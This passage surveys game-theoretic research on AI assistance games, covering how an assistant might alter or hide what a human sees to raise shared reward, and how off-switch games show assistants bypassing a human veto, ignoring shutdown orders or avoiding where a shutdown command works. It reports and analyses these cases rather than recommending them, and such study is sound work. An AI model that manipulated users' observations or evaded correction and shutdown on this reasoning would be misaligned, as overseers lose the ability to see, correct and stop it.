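With this definition, the rule about information extends to two players who share a reward. Every POAG has an optimal policy pair in which the assistant's policy doesn't interfere. To prove this, Emmons and colleagues choose the assistant's optimal policy that leaves the human least uncertain about the state. If a more informative policy had the same effects, it would also be optimal, because she could ignore the extra information. But it would leave her less uncertain, which contradicts the choice of the first policy. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch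 Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2025) also find that more information or communication never lowers the players' expected shared payoff, which isn't guaranteed for players with competing interests.

The definition for policies can be stricter than it sounds. If the assistant knows that a door is locked and could show this by visibly trying the handle, then not trying it counts as interference. The definition can also be more lenient, as when the programmer's thermometer shows a random number below zero when it is cold and a random number above zero when it is warm. An assistant that replaces every reading with its own estimate of the temperature destroys the original signal, but this doesn't count as interference because a programmer who knows about the replacement ends up better informed.

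### Disguising a choice to learn a preference

The assistant may also interfere because it needs information from the human. In this example, the programmer chooses between two machines for a job, and the assistant will later choose one on her behalf for another job. Some machines use graphics processors (GPUs) and others use ordinary processors (CPUs), which come from either Intel or AMD. She cares a lot about whether a machine uses a GPU or a CPU, and a little about whether a CPU comes from Intel or AMD. The assistant doesn't know either preference.

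Suppose both machines on offer have CPUs, one from each maker. If the assistant shows her the truth, she picks her favourite make and earns 1. The assistant learns nothing about GPUs from her choice, so it has to guess what kind of machine to use for the later job. A right guess is worth 10 and a wrong one 0. If the two kinds are equally likely to be her favourite, the expected total is 1 + 5 = 6.

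The assistant could instead make one of the machines look like a GPU machine. She then reveals her stronger preference by choosing between a GPU and a CPU, even though that isn't the real choice. She gets her favourite make only half the time, but the assistant learns what to choose later, so the expected total is 0.5 + 10 = 10.5.

This is interference both as an action and as a policy, because she can no longer tell from the display which machines are on offer, even if she knows that the assistant does this. The example is consistent with the earlier theorem about assistants without private information, because another optimal pair involves no interference. In that pair, she sees which machines are on offer and uses her choice as a code, taking the first machine if she prefers GPUs and the second if she prefers CPUs. The total is the same, 10.5. Emmons and colleagues consider this implausible,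 because she would have to ignore which machine she wants and the assistant would have to know the code.

A human is *naive* in her actions if she picks whatever brings the most immediate reward whenever her choice doesn't affect the state. In every optimal pair of policies for this game, either the human isn't naive in this sense or the assistant interferes with what she sees. Letting the assistant send messages doesn't change this, because the human is the one with information to share.

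### A summary instead of a manual

The third incentive comes from human error. The programmer has to choose between two flags, or options, for a command. The worse flag is worth 0, and the better one is worth 7 or 1 with equal probability. The assistant can show her the manual, which gives the exact values, or a short summary that only identifies the better flag.

Showing the summary is interference, because she could write it herself after reading the manual. A perfectly rational human would choose correctly with either. A Boltzmann-rational one picks a flag worth v over a flag worth 0 with probability

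e^(βv) / (e^(βv) + 1)

If the human has read only the summary, she values the better flag at 4, the average of 7 and 1. The table uses β = 1.

| What she has read | Value of the better flag to her | Chance that she picks it | Expected reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Summary | 4 | 98.2% | 3.93 |
| Manual, when the difference is large | 7 | 99.9% | 6.99 |
| Manual, when the difference is small | 1 | 73.1% | 0.73 |

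The two manual cases average 3.86, slightly less than the 3.93 from the summary, so the assistant shows her the summary. Neither player has private information here, and the assistant's choice is interference as a policy as well as an action. The theorem that protected her earlier doesn't apply because it assumes she plays optimally.

Surprisingly, the manual is better when β is below about 0.77, where she makes more mistakes. Emmons and colleagues prove that for a single decision, extra information never reduces the expected reward if β is small enough. For large β, they show that withholding information is better when the information affects only how much better the best option is, not which option is best. The paper prints the inequality for this result the wrong way round, but its explanation and proof make the direction clear. A similar example exists for every β, because multiplying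 β by a number has the same effect on her choices as multiplying all the rewards by that number.

The calculation doesn't depend on the manual's length, although Emmons and colleagues motivate the example by saying that a long manual is easier to misread. The summary helps because it doesn't tell the human when the choice is almost trivial, so she chooses as carefully as if 4 points were always at stake. Real people who are careless about trivial choices may be saving effort, which this reward function doesn't include. An assistant would need better evidence about why someone makes mistakes before using this argument to withhold a manual from them.

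### What a free channel would fix

Emmons and colleagues also consider versions of these games in which the players can send each other unlimited messages at no cost.

| Example | What is missing | Interference as a whole policy? | Does free communication remove the need? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Filtered list | The human doesn't know what is compatible | No | Yes, if the assistant can message the human |
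| Disguised machines | The assistant doesn't know her preference | Yes | Yes, if she can message the assistant |
| Summary | Nothing, but she makes mistakes | Yes | No |

If the assistant can send messages, it can show the human the full list and say which versions work. If both players can send messages, every POAG has an optimal pair of policies in which the human is naive and the assistant doesn't interfere. In the last row, both players already see the same page, so neither has anything useful to tell the other.

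Real messages take time to read, and the two sides may misunderstand each other. The assistant can easily ask the programmer which kind of machine she prefers for one decision, but asking about hundreds would be tiresome. Emmons and colleagues therefore expect interference to matter in practice even for assistants that can send text. Still, their first two examples depend on an obstacle that a sentence of text would often remove. Before accepting interference as the best the assistant can do, a designer should ask why it can't send that sentence.

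### Five products and a forgetful shop window

In the examples so far, the human loses little or nothing when the assistant hides something. Emmons and colleagues also simulated a game in which each act of interference destroys information she could have used. Each of five products has two qualities, drawn at random between 0 and 1, and its value is their sum. The human sees one quality of every product, and the assistant sees the other quality of some of them. The assistant can hide products. The human then makes a Boltzmann-rational choice from the rest, which means she is more likely to pick a product the better it looks to her. She doesn't consider why a product might be missing.

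They prove that an assistant that must hide a fixed number of products should hide those with the lowest quality on its side, counting any quality it can't see as 0.5. They then estimate the average reward in each setting from 30,000 simulated rounds.

The experiment varied β from 0.01 to 100, with an assistant that knew two of the five qualities. At low β, when the human chose almost at random, the assistant did best by hiding four products, which made the choice for her. When she was more rational, hiding products did more harm because it removed some that she had good reason to want.

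| Products hidden | Human chooses at random | Human always picks what looks best to her |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.000 | 1.333 |
| 1 | 1.052 | 1.352 |
| 2 | 1.083 | 1.333 |
| 3 | 1.125 | 1.292 |
| 4 | 1.208 | 1.208 |

The simulation also varied how much the assistant knew. When it knew nothing, every product it hid lowered the average, as the theorem about private information suggests. The more it knew, the more it gained by hiding products, up to a point. When the human always picked what looked best, an assistant that knew all five qualities did best by hiding two or three products, for an average of 1.417.

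But hiding products helps the human much less than telling her what the assistant knows. If the assistant knows two qualities and can tell her what they are, a human who uses them well averages about 1.40. Compared with showing everything, hiding one product raises her average by less than a third as much.

### Experiments that changed what people saw or could choose

Emmons and colleagues didn't test their theory with people. An earlier project did test whether software can help people by altering what they see. Reddy, Levine and Dragan (2020), in *Assisted Perception*, start from the idea that people often misjudge the state of the world in systematic ways. Their assistant can't change how someone interprets an observation, so it changes the observation. It chooses the one that it predicts will bring the person's belief closest to its own:

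õ = argmin D_KL(b ‖ b̂_H)

Here b is the assistant's belief about the state, b̂_H is its prediction of the person's belief after they see õ, and D_KL measures how far apart two probability distributions are. The assistant learns to predict people's beliefs from earlier attempts at known tasks, by inferring which beliefs would explain the actions people took. When it is helping, it doesn't need to know the person's goal.

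Twelve people each tried four tasks. In the first, they had to recognise a handwritten digit from one row of pixels at a time, and the assistant chose which row to reveal next. Their average accuracy was 74.2 percent, compared with 71.7 percent when the rows appeared in random order.

In a driving game, the video kept freezing for a few frames, and people steered as if the frozen picture were current. The assistant replaced those frames with its own prediction of where the car was. People drove much better with the predicted frames. On a scale from 1 to 7, their agreement that they could keep the car on the road rose from 1.67 to 3.75. Their agreement that the picture was sometimes delayed fell from 6.83 to 4.25, even though the delay was the same in both conditions.

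In the third task, people navigated a grid using descriptions of nearby objects, some of which were missing from their maps. The assistant learned to stop mentioning those objects, and people reached their goals faster. In the last task, people landing a spacecraft seemed to underestimate its tilt. The assistant learned to exaggerate the tilt indicator by a different amount for each person, and they kept the craft more level.

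In these last two tasks, people always used the trained assistant after playing without it, so practice may have helped. Reddy and colleagues think this was a minor factor, because performance improved sharply when the assistance began. They also couldn't measure what people believed, so they don't know whether more accurate beliefs caused the improvement. They could measure beliefs in simulated users in a model of a house. The success rate there rose from 73 to 100 percent, and the users assigned a higher probability to their true location.

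The exaggerated tilt indicator shows again why it matters whether we look at one action or the whole policy. Each reading is false at face value. But if each displayed angle corresponds to only one real angle, a pilot who knew the rule could work out the true tilt, so the policy as a whole loses no information.

Reddy and colleagues' assistant, however, tries to make the person's beliefs accurate, while a POAG assistant maximises a reward over states, so accurate beliefs matter only as a means to that reward. If both assistants knew what the manual said about the two flags, Reddy and colleagues' assistant would show the programmer the manual, while the POAG assistant would show her the summary. *Building Assistive Sensorimotor Interfaces through Human-in-the-Loop Machine Learning* (Reddy, 2022) nonetheless describes the method as a way to "trick" the person into the correct estimate.

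A larger experiment by Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, comes closer to the filtered list. They had 1,600 people play a game in which a wildfire spreads across a grid and the player puts out one burning tile at a time. An AI system scored the tiles, and the player could choose only from those with scores close enough to the best. At the most effective cutoff, players did about 30 percent better than people without help and about 2 percent better than the AI system alone.

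The tiles that players couldn't choose stayed on the screen in a faded colour, so the system limited what people could do without limiting what they could see. The experiment is good evidence that a shorter list of options can help, at least in this game, but it doesn't show that the other options need to be hidden.

### Would she agree to it?

The programmer might not want an assistant that manages what she sees, even if her software works better as a result. The reward in all three examples doesn't include this preference. It depends on whether CUDA works, which machine runs the job and which flag she picks, but not on how the assistant brought about those outcomes.

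A designer can add the objection to R, which already takes the assistant's action as an input. Suppose the reward falls by c whenever the assistant interferes. The assistant then stops showing the summary once c exceeds 0.07, stops filtering the list once c exceeds 0.47, and stops disguising the machines only once c exceeds 4.5. So the assistant would give her the manual even if she only mildly disliked interference, but it would still disguise the machines to learn whether she prefers GPUs if her dislike were much stronger.

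Adding c also takes these cases outside the theorems. An action counts as interference only if a more informative action has the *same* immediate reward, and the penalty makes the rewards differ. State augmentation has a similar result. If the state records what she has seen, two actions that show her different things affect the state differently, so neither can count as interfering compared with the other. The formal definition doesn't cover someone with a perception-based preference, because it applies only when her observations have no value of their own.

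Perception-based preferences can favour hiding things as well as showing them. In the logging example, suppose that seeing a failure message lowers the programmer's payoff by v, apart from the value of anything she learns from it about CUDA. Switching logging on is then worth 0.5 − 0.5v, so the assistant leaves it off if v is above 1. She never gets to run her experiment, but that is the better outcome for her given how much she dislikes the message. Anton's preference was harder to write down because his payoff depended on what he believed as well as what he had seen.

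It also matters whether she objects to the interference itself or to finding out about it. In the first case, her preference is world-based, and she would mind even a filter she never discovered. If the designer instead penalizes the assistant when she notices the filter, the assistant can avoid the penalty by making the filter harder to notice. That would be a correct solution for someone who cares only about what they perceive, but it would make things worse for the programmer who doesn't want anyone to manage her.

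If the assistant doesn't know how large c is, c is part of θ and the assistant has to learn it. The human's complaints may not reveal it, because she can complain only about what she notices, and someone who sees a short list of versions has little reason to suspect that a longer one existed. An assistant that treats her silence as consent makes the same mistake as the builder whose client approved a house with hidden flaws.

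The ratings in Reddy and colleagues' driving game suggest that people can like the effects of altered observations. But the questions covered control and delay, not whether people minded that the software had made up the pictures of the road they saw. A driver might be happy with this in a game but want to know about it in a real car.

Emmons and colleagues suggest that future systems could tell users when interference occurs and let them override it. For the filtered list, this could be a note that the assistant has hidden six incompatible versions, with a button to show them. The note would hardly inconvenience the programmer, and she could still install a working version on the first try. With the disguised machines, telling her about the disguise would amount to asking which kind she prefers, so the assistant might as well ask. With the flags, a link to the manual would let her decide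 whether to read it and lose the 0.07 points that the model predicts.

The notice would also help if the assistant were wrong or had other aims. In all of these examples, the assistant knows which versions are compatible and wants only what the programmer wants. An assistant with outdated information, or one built to promote a particular version, could show her the same short list. Without the button, she couldn't tell the difference before installing anything.

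## Deleting files on an unknown system: the off switch when human and assistant know different things

A button that restores the hidden software versions helps the programmer only if the assistant leaves it working, and the same is true of an off switch. But an agent with almost any goal has a reason to disable its off switch, because it can't achieve that goal once it has been turned off. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues argued in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) that an assistance game can remove this reason, because an assistant that shares the human's reward but is unsure what that reward is does better by leaving the switch alone.

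### Why an unsure assistant waits

The assistant is considering one action, which is worth U to the human. The human knows U, which may be negative, and the assistant doesn't. It moves first and has three options:

- act at once, bypassing the human, for a reward of U,
- propose the action and wait, after which the human either allows it (U) or switches the assistant off (0),
- switch itself off (0).

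A rational human allows the action if U is at least zero and otherwise presses the switch, so waiting always brings the larger of U and 0. The other two options commit the assistant before it knows which is larger. The advantage of waiting is therefore

Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

This is never negative, and it is positive whenever the assistant thinks that the action could turn out either way.

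Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, works through an example of Russell's. Rob, an AI assistant, is deciding whether to book Alice an expensive hotel, whose value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60. Booking it outright has an expected value of 10. If Rob asks first, Alice says yes with probability 0.6, in which case the hotel is worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18. If the range is −10 to 90 instead, Rob can be more confident that Alice wants the hotel, but asking is still slightly better, at 40.5 compared with 40 for booking outright.

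The gain from waiting depends on Alice's answer tracking U. If she allowed the action with a fixed probability p, whatever it was worth, waiting would be worth p · E[U], which is never more than the better of acting and switching off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare such a switch to lightning, which also stops a machine without giving it any information.

To give a useful answer, the human has to know more than her own preferences. Alice may know exactly how much she values a quiet room and still approve a noisy one, because Rob has read about the building work next door and she hasn't. If her reward is R(s, a; θ), she needs to know the relevant part of the state s as well as her preferences θ. The off-switch game combines both into one number and assumes she knows it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention the opposite case in a footnote, where they point out that a robot that knew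 the human's utility function perfectly would still need an off switch, because it might lack some fact that the human has.

### Legacy code and modern code

Garber and colleagues remove this premise in their partially observable off-switch game. The assistant has the same three options, but each player sees only part of the state. In their main example, a user wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only she knows which. The assistant has either legacy code for the job, which works only on version 1.0, or modern code, which works only on version 2.0, and only the assistant knows which. The four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

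| | Legacy code | Modern code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Version 1.0 | +3 (deletes the files) | −5 (crashes the computer) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 (fails without damage) | +5 (deletes the files faster) |

Suppose the assistant always waits. A user with version 1.0 doesn't know which code she is being offered, so she averages +3 and −5, gets −1 and refuses. A user with version 2.0 averages −1 and +5, gets 2 and agrees. The average payoff across the two versions is 1.

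Now suppose the assistant runs legacy code immediately and waits only when it has modern code. The user gives the same answers as before.

| State | Assistant always waits | Assistant runs legacy code at once |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Version 1.0, legacy code | User refuses: 0 | Code runs: +3 |
| Version 1.0, modern code | User refuses: 0 | User refuses: 0 |
| Version 2.0, legacy code | User agrees: −1 | Code runs: −1 |
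| Version 2.0, modern code | User agrees: +5 | User agrees: +5 |
| Average | 1 | 7/4 |

Only the first row differs, but that difference makes always waiting suboptimal. Garber and colleagues show that the policies in the last column are the only optimal pair. The user is perfectly rational and the assistant has exactly the same reward as she does, yet it bypasses her veto half the time.

The human refuses to run legacy code when it would have worked and agrees when it will fail. If the assistant asked about legacy code and she said no, it could infer that she had version 1.0 and that running the code was therefore worth 3. Her refusal can thus prove that the action is good, whereas in the original game a refusal is always evidence that the action is harmful.

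*Human Control*, by Carey and Everitt (2023), lists conditions that together ensure a CIRL assistant shuts down when it should. Two of them fail in this example: that the human never requests a shutdown when she would be better off without one, and that the assistant knows what she has observed.

If the assistant could send the user one message saying which code it had, she would allow the cases worth +3 and +5 and refuse the rest, for an average payoff of 2. Bypassing her is best only when the assistant can't tell her this.

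### Who should decide?

Garber and colleagues call a player's observations redundant if they add no information about the state to what the other player observes. There is an optimal policy pair in which the assistant always waits if its own observations are redundant, and one in which it never waits if the human's are. In both cases, the players lose nothing by leaving the decision to the player who knows everything the other knows about the state, even if that player's knowledge is incomplete.

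The original game and CIRL both fall under the first case, because the assistant has no information of its own. In the second case, the assistant knows everything the human does, including her preferences, so a reward that depends only on the outcome gives it no reason to ask her. In the file example, each player knows something the other doesn't, so neither result applies.

Garber and colleagues show with a second version of the example that telling the human more does not always make the assistant defer more. The operating system is now 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0, the code is of type A or type B, and all six combinations are equally likely.

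| | Type A | Type B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

At first, the user sees only the first digit of her version number. If the assistant always waits for her decision, she refuses when the digit is 1, because the payoffs in those four cells average −0.75, and agrees when it is 2. This gives an average payoff of 1 over all six cells, and the assistant can't do better by bypassing her.

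Now she can see the full version number. If the assistant still always waits, she refuses on 1.0, where the average reward is −2, and agrees on 1.1 and 2.0, for an overall average of 7/6. The assistant does best by running type A code without asking and waiting for her only on type B. This gains the +1 that she would have refused on version 1.0. Because she knows the version, she still refuses type B code there and avoids the −5, the worst outcome. The overall average rises to 4/3.

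Asking is now a signal, because if she knows the assistant's policy, she can infer from a request for permission that the code is type B. Garber and colleagues prove a similar result for explicit messages. For any limit on the number of different messages the assistant can send, there is a game in which it always waits under that limit but almost never waits if allowed one more message. Reducing what the assistant knows, or what the human can say, can also make it wait less. None of this happens if the assistant can send her everything it has observed, because she then has all its information and it can always wait.

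These effects can also occur when the user ignores what the assistant's choice reveals, which Garber and colleagues think is closer to how people behave in experiments. Giving such a user more information can still make the assistant wait less. It can also lower the reward, which never happens when both players choose optimally. The assistant may therefore prefer to keep her less informed, which gives it another reason for observation interference.

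### Mistakes, noise and the cost of asking

Even when the human knows the payoff, she may choose badly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. For a Boltzmann-rational human, they split the advantage of waiting into the gain from her choices tracking U, which grows with the assistant's uncertainty, and the loss the assistant would expect if she overruled it at random.

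Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, found exactly where the two balance. If the assistant's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, it waits when

|μ| ≤ βσ²/2

where β is larger for people who make fewer mistakes. With β = 1 and σ = 2, the limit is 2, so an assistant that expects the action to be worth 3 goes ahead without asking. For a more careful person with β = 2, the limit is 4 and it asks. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) covers arbitrary beliefs and patterns of error, and reduces the assistant's choice to five statistics. Agrawal and colleagues also show that two assistants that would each defer on their own can stop deferring when they act together, unless the value of their joint action is simply the sum of the separate values.

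Neth points out that the assistant may also misunderstand a correct answer. In the second hotel example, suppose Rob mishears a fraction ε of Alice's answers, taking yes for no or no for yes. Asking and obeying is then worth 40.5 − 41ε, which is less than the 40 from booking outright once ε exceeds about 1.2 percent. Above that rate, Rob should book the hotel even after hearing a no, because the no is too likely to be a misheard yes. In the first example, where Rob is much less sure about the hotel, the limit is about 31 percent. A refusal can therefore stop a confident assistant only if the assistant very rarely mishears answers.

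Neth's other objection is that an assistant may not value information. The argument for waiting assumes that the assistant maximises expected utility and is certain to update by Bayes' rule. A designer might prefer an assistant that gives extra weight to the worst case, but such an agent sometimes turns down free information because the information might mislead it. Exact Bayesian updating is also computationally intractable in general, so a real system could only approximate it. Neth argues that any chance of updating wrongly, however small, makes it rational to refuse free information in some situations.

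Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, model the learning explicitly. The human sends the assistant a set of comparisons, such as which of two amounts of butter makes the better risotto, and the assistant estimates her utility function from them. They find that when the human's rationality is limited, the assistant still has to be uncertain about her utility to leave its off switch alone, and that she gains nothing by lying. They also study how the cost of sending messages changes the best strategies.

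#### Repeated questions

In *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* (2022), Rachel Freedman and Adam Gleave relax three assumptions, including one about how much a question bothers the human. In Rob's second example, asking is worth only 0.5, so he should book without asking if the question would bother Alice more than that. Freedman and Gleave describe a household robot that asks whether to shut down before it picks up each mug, which nobody would want. An agent is corrigible if it lets people correct it or shut it down, and they suggest that a robot may be corrigible enough if it asks only when it is really unsure and stops when told to.

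Freedman and Gleave also let the game run for 100 rounds. The assistant proposes an action worth −1, and the human tells it to shut down. If it obeys, it earns nothing more. If it stays on without acting, it can propose another action in the next round, and that action might be worth 1 in every remaining round. So it ignores the order, but drops the action she objected to. Freedman and Gleave fix this by letting the human answer "wait" as well as "shut down". She then chooses "shut down" only if no other action is worth proposing, so the assistant has no reason to disobey.

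#### An error in the reward function

Unlike the objections so far, *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) considers an assistant with the wrong set of possible rewards. The assistant can take a safe route worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. In one case in ten, a programming error has reversed a sign, and the assistant thinks the risky route is worth 2 + 52θ. It then values the risky route at 2 or 54, more than the safe route either way, so nothing the human tells it about θ can change its choice.

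When θ is 1, the faulty assistant loses 50. This happens 5 percent of the time, so it lowers the average reward by 2.5, which is more than the reward of at most 2 available in the other cases. Adding a shutdown command doesn't help, because the faulty assistant ignores it too. If the designer hard-codes obedience to the command, the human can order the safe route and shut the assistant down if it disobeys, for an average reward of 0.9. But if the assistant can avoid the place where the command works, the faulty version does so and the average is negative again.

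Carey's example undermines the theorem about waiting as a safety argument, though it doesn't contradict the theorem itself. The theorem assumes that the assistant's beliefs about the reward are correct, but people want an off switch largely in case the designer has made a mistake. The same problem arises when the assistant has finished learning. Gleave describes an assistant that is convinced you love vanilla ice cream and treats your request for chocolate as a bias against admitting it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a related limit, which is that an assistant with other ways to learn about the reward may disable the switch, learn that way instead, and then decide for itself.

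*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) defends the original idea for the cases that matter most. A theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley implies that, under certain conditions, an agent will prevent people from pressing its off switch if it expects to do better by staying on. Thorstad replies that this describes the agent's preferences before anyone has asked it to stop. For example, Thorstad's dog would rather eat what it finds on a walk, but drops it when told to. Thorstad argues that a request to shut down is a credible sign that something terrible may happen, so an agent that cares about human preferences should take it seriously. We should still expect a catastrophe only if we assume that the agent is badly confused about those preferences or barely cares about them.

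Carey's faulty assistant is confused in this way, though only because Carey built the error in. The file example poses a different difficulty for Thorstad's argument, because the assistant isn't confused and a refusal still doesn't mean the code is harmful. But the user can say only yes or no. If she could add that her computer runs version 1.0, the assistant would know why she refused. Thorstad's argument is strongest when people can explain their worries and know at least as much about the danger as the assistant does.

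### Steering a robot with one block

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) uses "corrigible" in a different sense. Its game has no off switch, and a robot is corrigible if the human can steer it towards any goal, whatever the robot initially believed. Both players see the full state and know the robot's initial belief, but only the human knows the goal.

In the running example, two blocks are already stacked. The human adds a third and the robot a fourth. One target shape has both new blocks at the side, and the other has one at the side and one on top. Each correctly placed block adds 1 to the reward, and each misplaced block subtracts 1.

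Suppose the robot assumes that the human builds as if alone. Someone who wants the first shape always starts at the side, while someone who wants the second is equally happy to start in either place. If the robot's initial probability for the first shape is b, then after seeing a block at the side it becomes

2b / (1 + b)

This is below one half whenever b is below one third. The robot then puts its own block on top and completes the second shape. If the human starts on top instead, the robot adds a block at the side, which also completes the second shape. She cannot get the first shape, no matter how rational the robot assumes she is.

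The paper's remedy is a robot that expects the human to anticipate how a slightly error-prone robot would respond. Someone who wants the second shape then has a small reason to start by placing a block on top, because the robot is less likely to make a mistake after that move. The robot therefore treats a block at the side as a sign that the human wants the first shape. If the human is perfectly rational, the robot's probability for the first shape rises to 1 from any starting point above zero.

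The proof that this is optimal covers games in which each goal has its own best opening moves and the human loses nothing by using them. One round of such reasoning is enough in those games, and the computing time grows only in proportion to the number of goals and actions. Numerical comparisons in the block game match the theory. But when b is below one third, the human's incentive to signal shrinks exponentially as the anticipated robot becomes more reliable, so even rare human mistakes could make the signal unclear. The paper leaves open what to do when one move is best for several goals.

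In the block game, the human knows exactly what she wants the robot to do, and the robot has to learn to interpret her. The result solves that problem, which doesn't arise in the file example. The assistant with legacy code can already interpret the user's refusal perfectly, but the user doesn't know what she is refusing.

### Should she give up the veto?

By the reward in the file example, running legacy code without asking is best. Whether the user has reason to allow it is a separate question, which she has to answer from what she can see. She knows her own version, so the relevant averages for her are these:

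| User's version | Assistant always waits | Assistant runs legacy code at once | Assistant names the code, then waits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2.0 | 2 | 2 | 2.5 |

If the assistant is exactly as Garber and colleagues describe it, she gains by giving up the veto on version 1.0 and loses nothing on version 2.0. She would do at least as well on either version if the assistant told her what it had found and let her decide.

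She can't easily check that the assistant fits the description, though. On version 2.0, all the code it runs without permission fails, just as it might if the assistant were broken. Suppose a faulty assistant would cause a loss of 50, as in Carey's example, and her veto would prevent it. Before she looks up her version, permission to bypass her is worth 0.75 if the assistant is sound. She should refuse permission if she thinks the chance of such a fault is above about 1.5 percent. The reward over states includes the full loss, but an assistant that assumes its own model is correct ignores the possibility of a fault when it works out the best policy.

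The human might object to code running without her permission, even if it works, just as a programmer might dislike having her list filtered. Garber and colleagues warn that the payoff function may not represent all of a person's preferences.

One response is to rank deference above the task. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) replaces the single reward with five objectives in strict order of priority: deference, keeping the off switch accessible, truthfulness, low impact and, last, the task. The paper proves that this agent is corrigible in the partially observable off-switch game. For longer interactions, it bounds the probability of a safety violation even when the agent has learned each objective with a slight error.

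In the file example, an assistant that always had to ask would average 1 instead of 7/4. If the designer only forbade it to run code without permission, it could raise its average to 5/4 by switching itself off whenever it had legacy code and asking only about modern code. It would then never bypass the user's veto, but a user with version 1.0 would never hear about the code that could have deleted her files.
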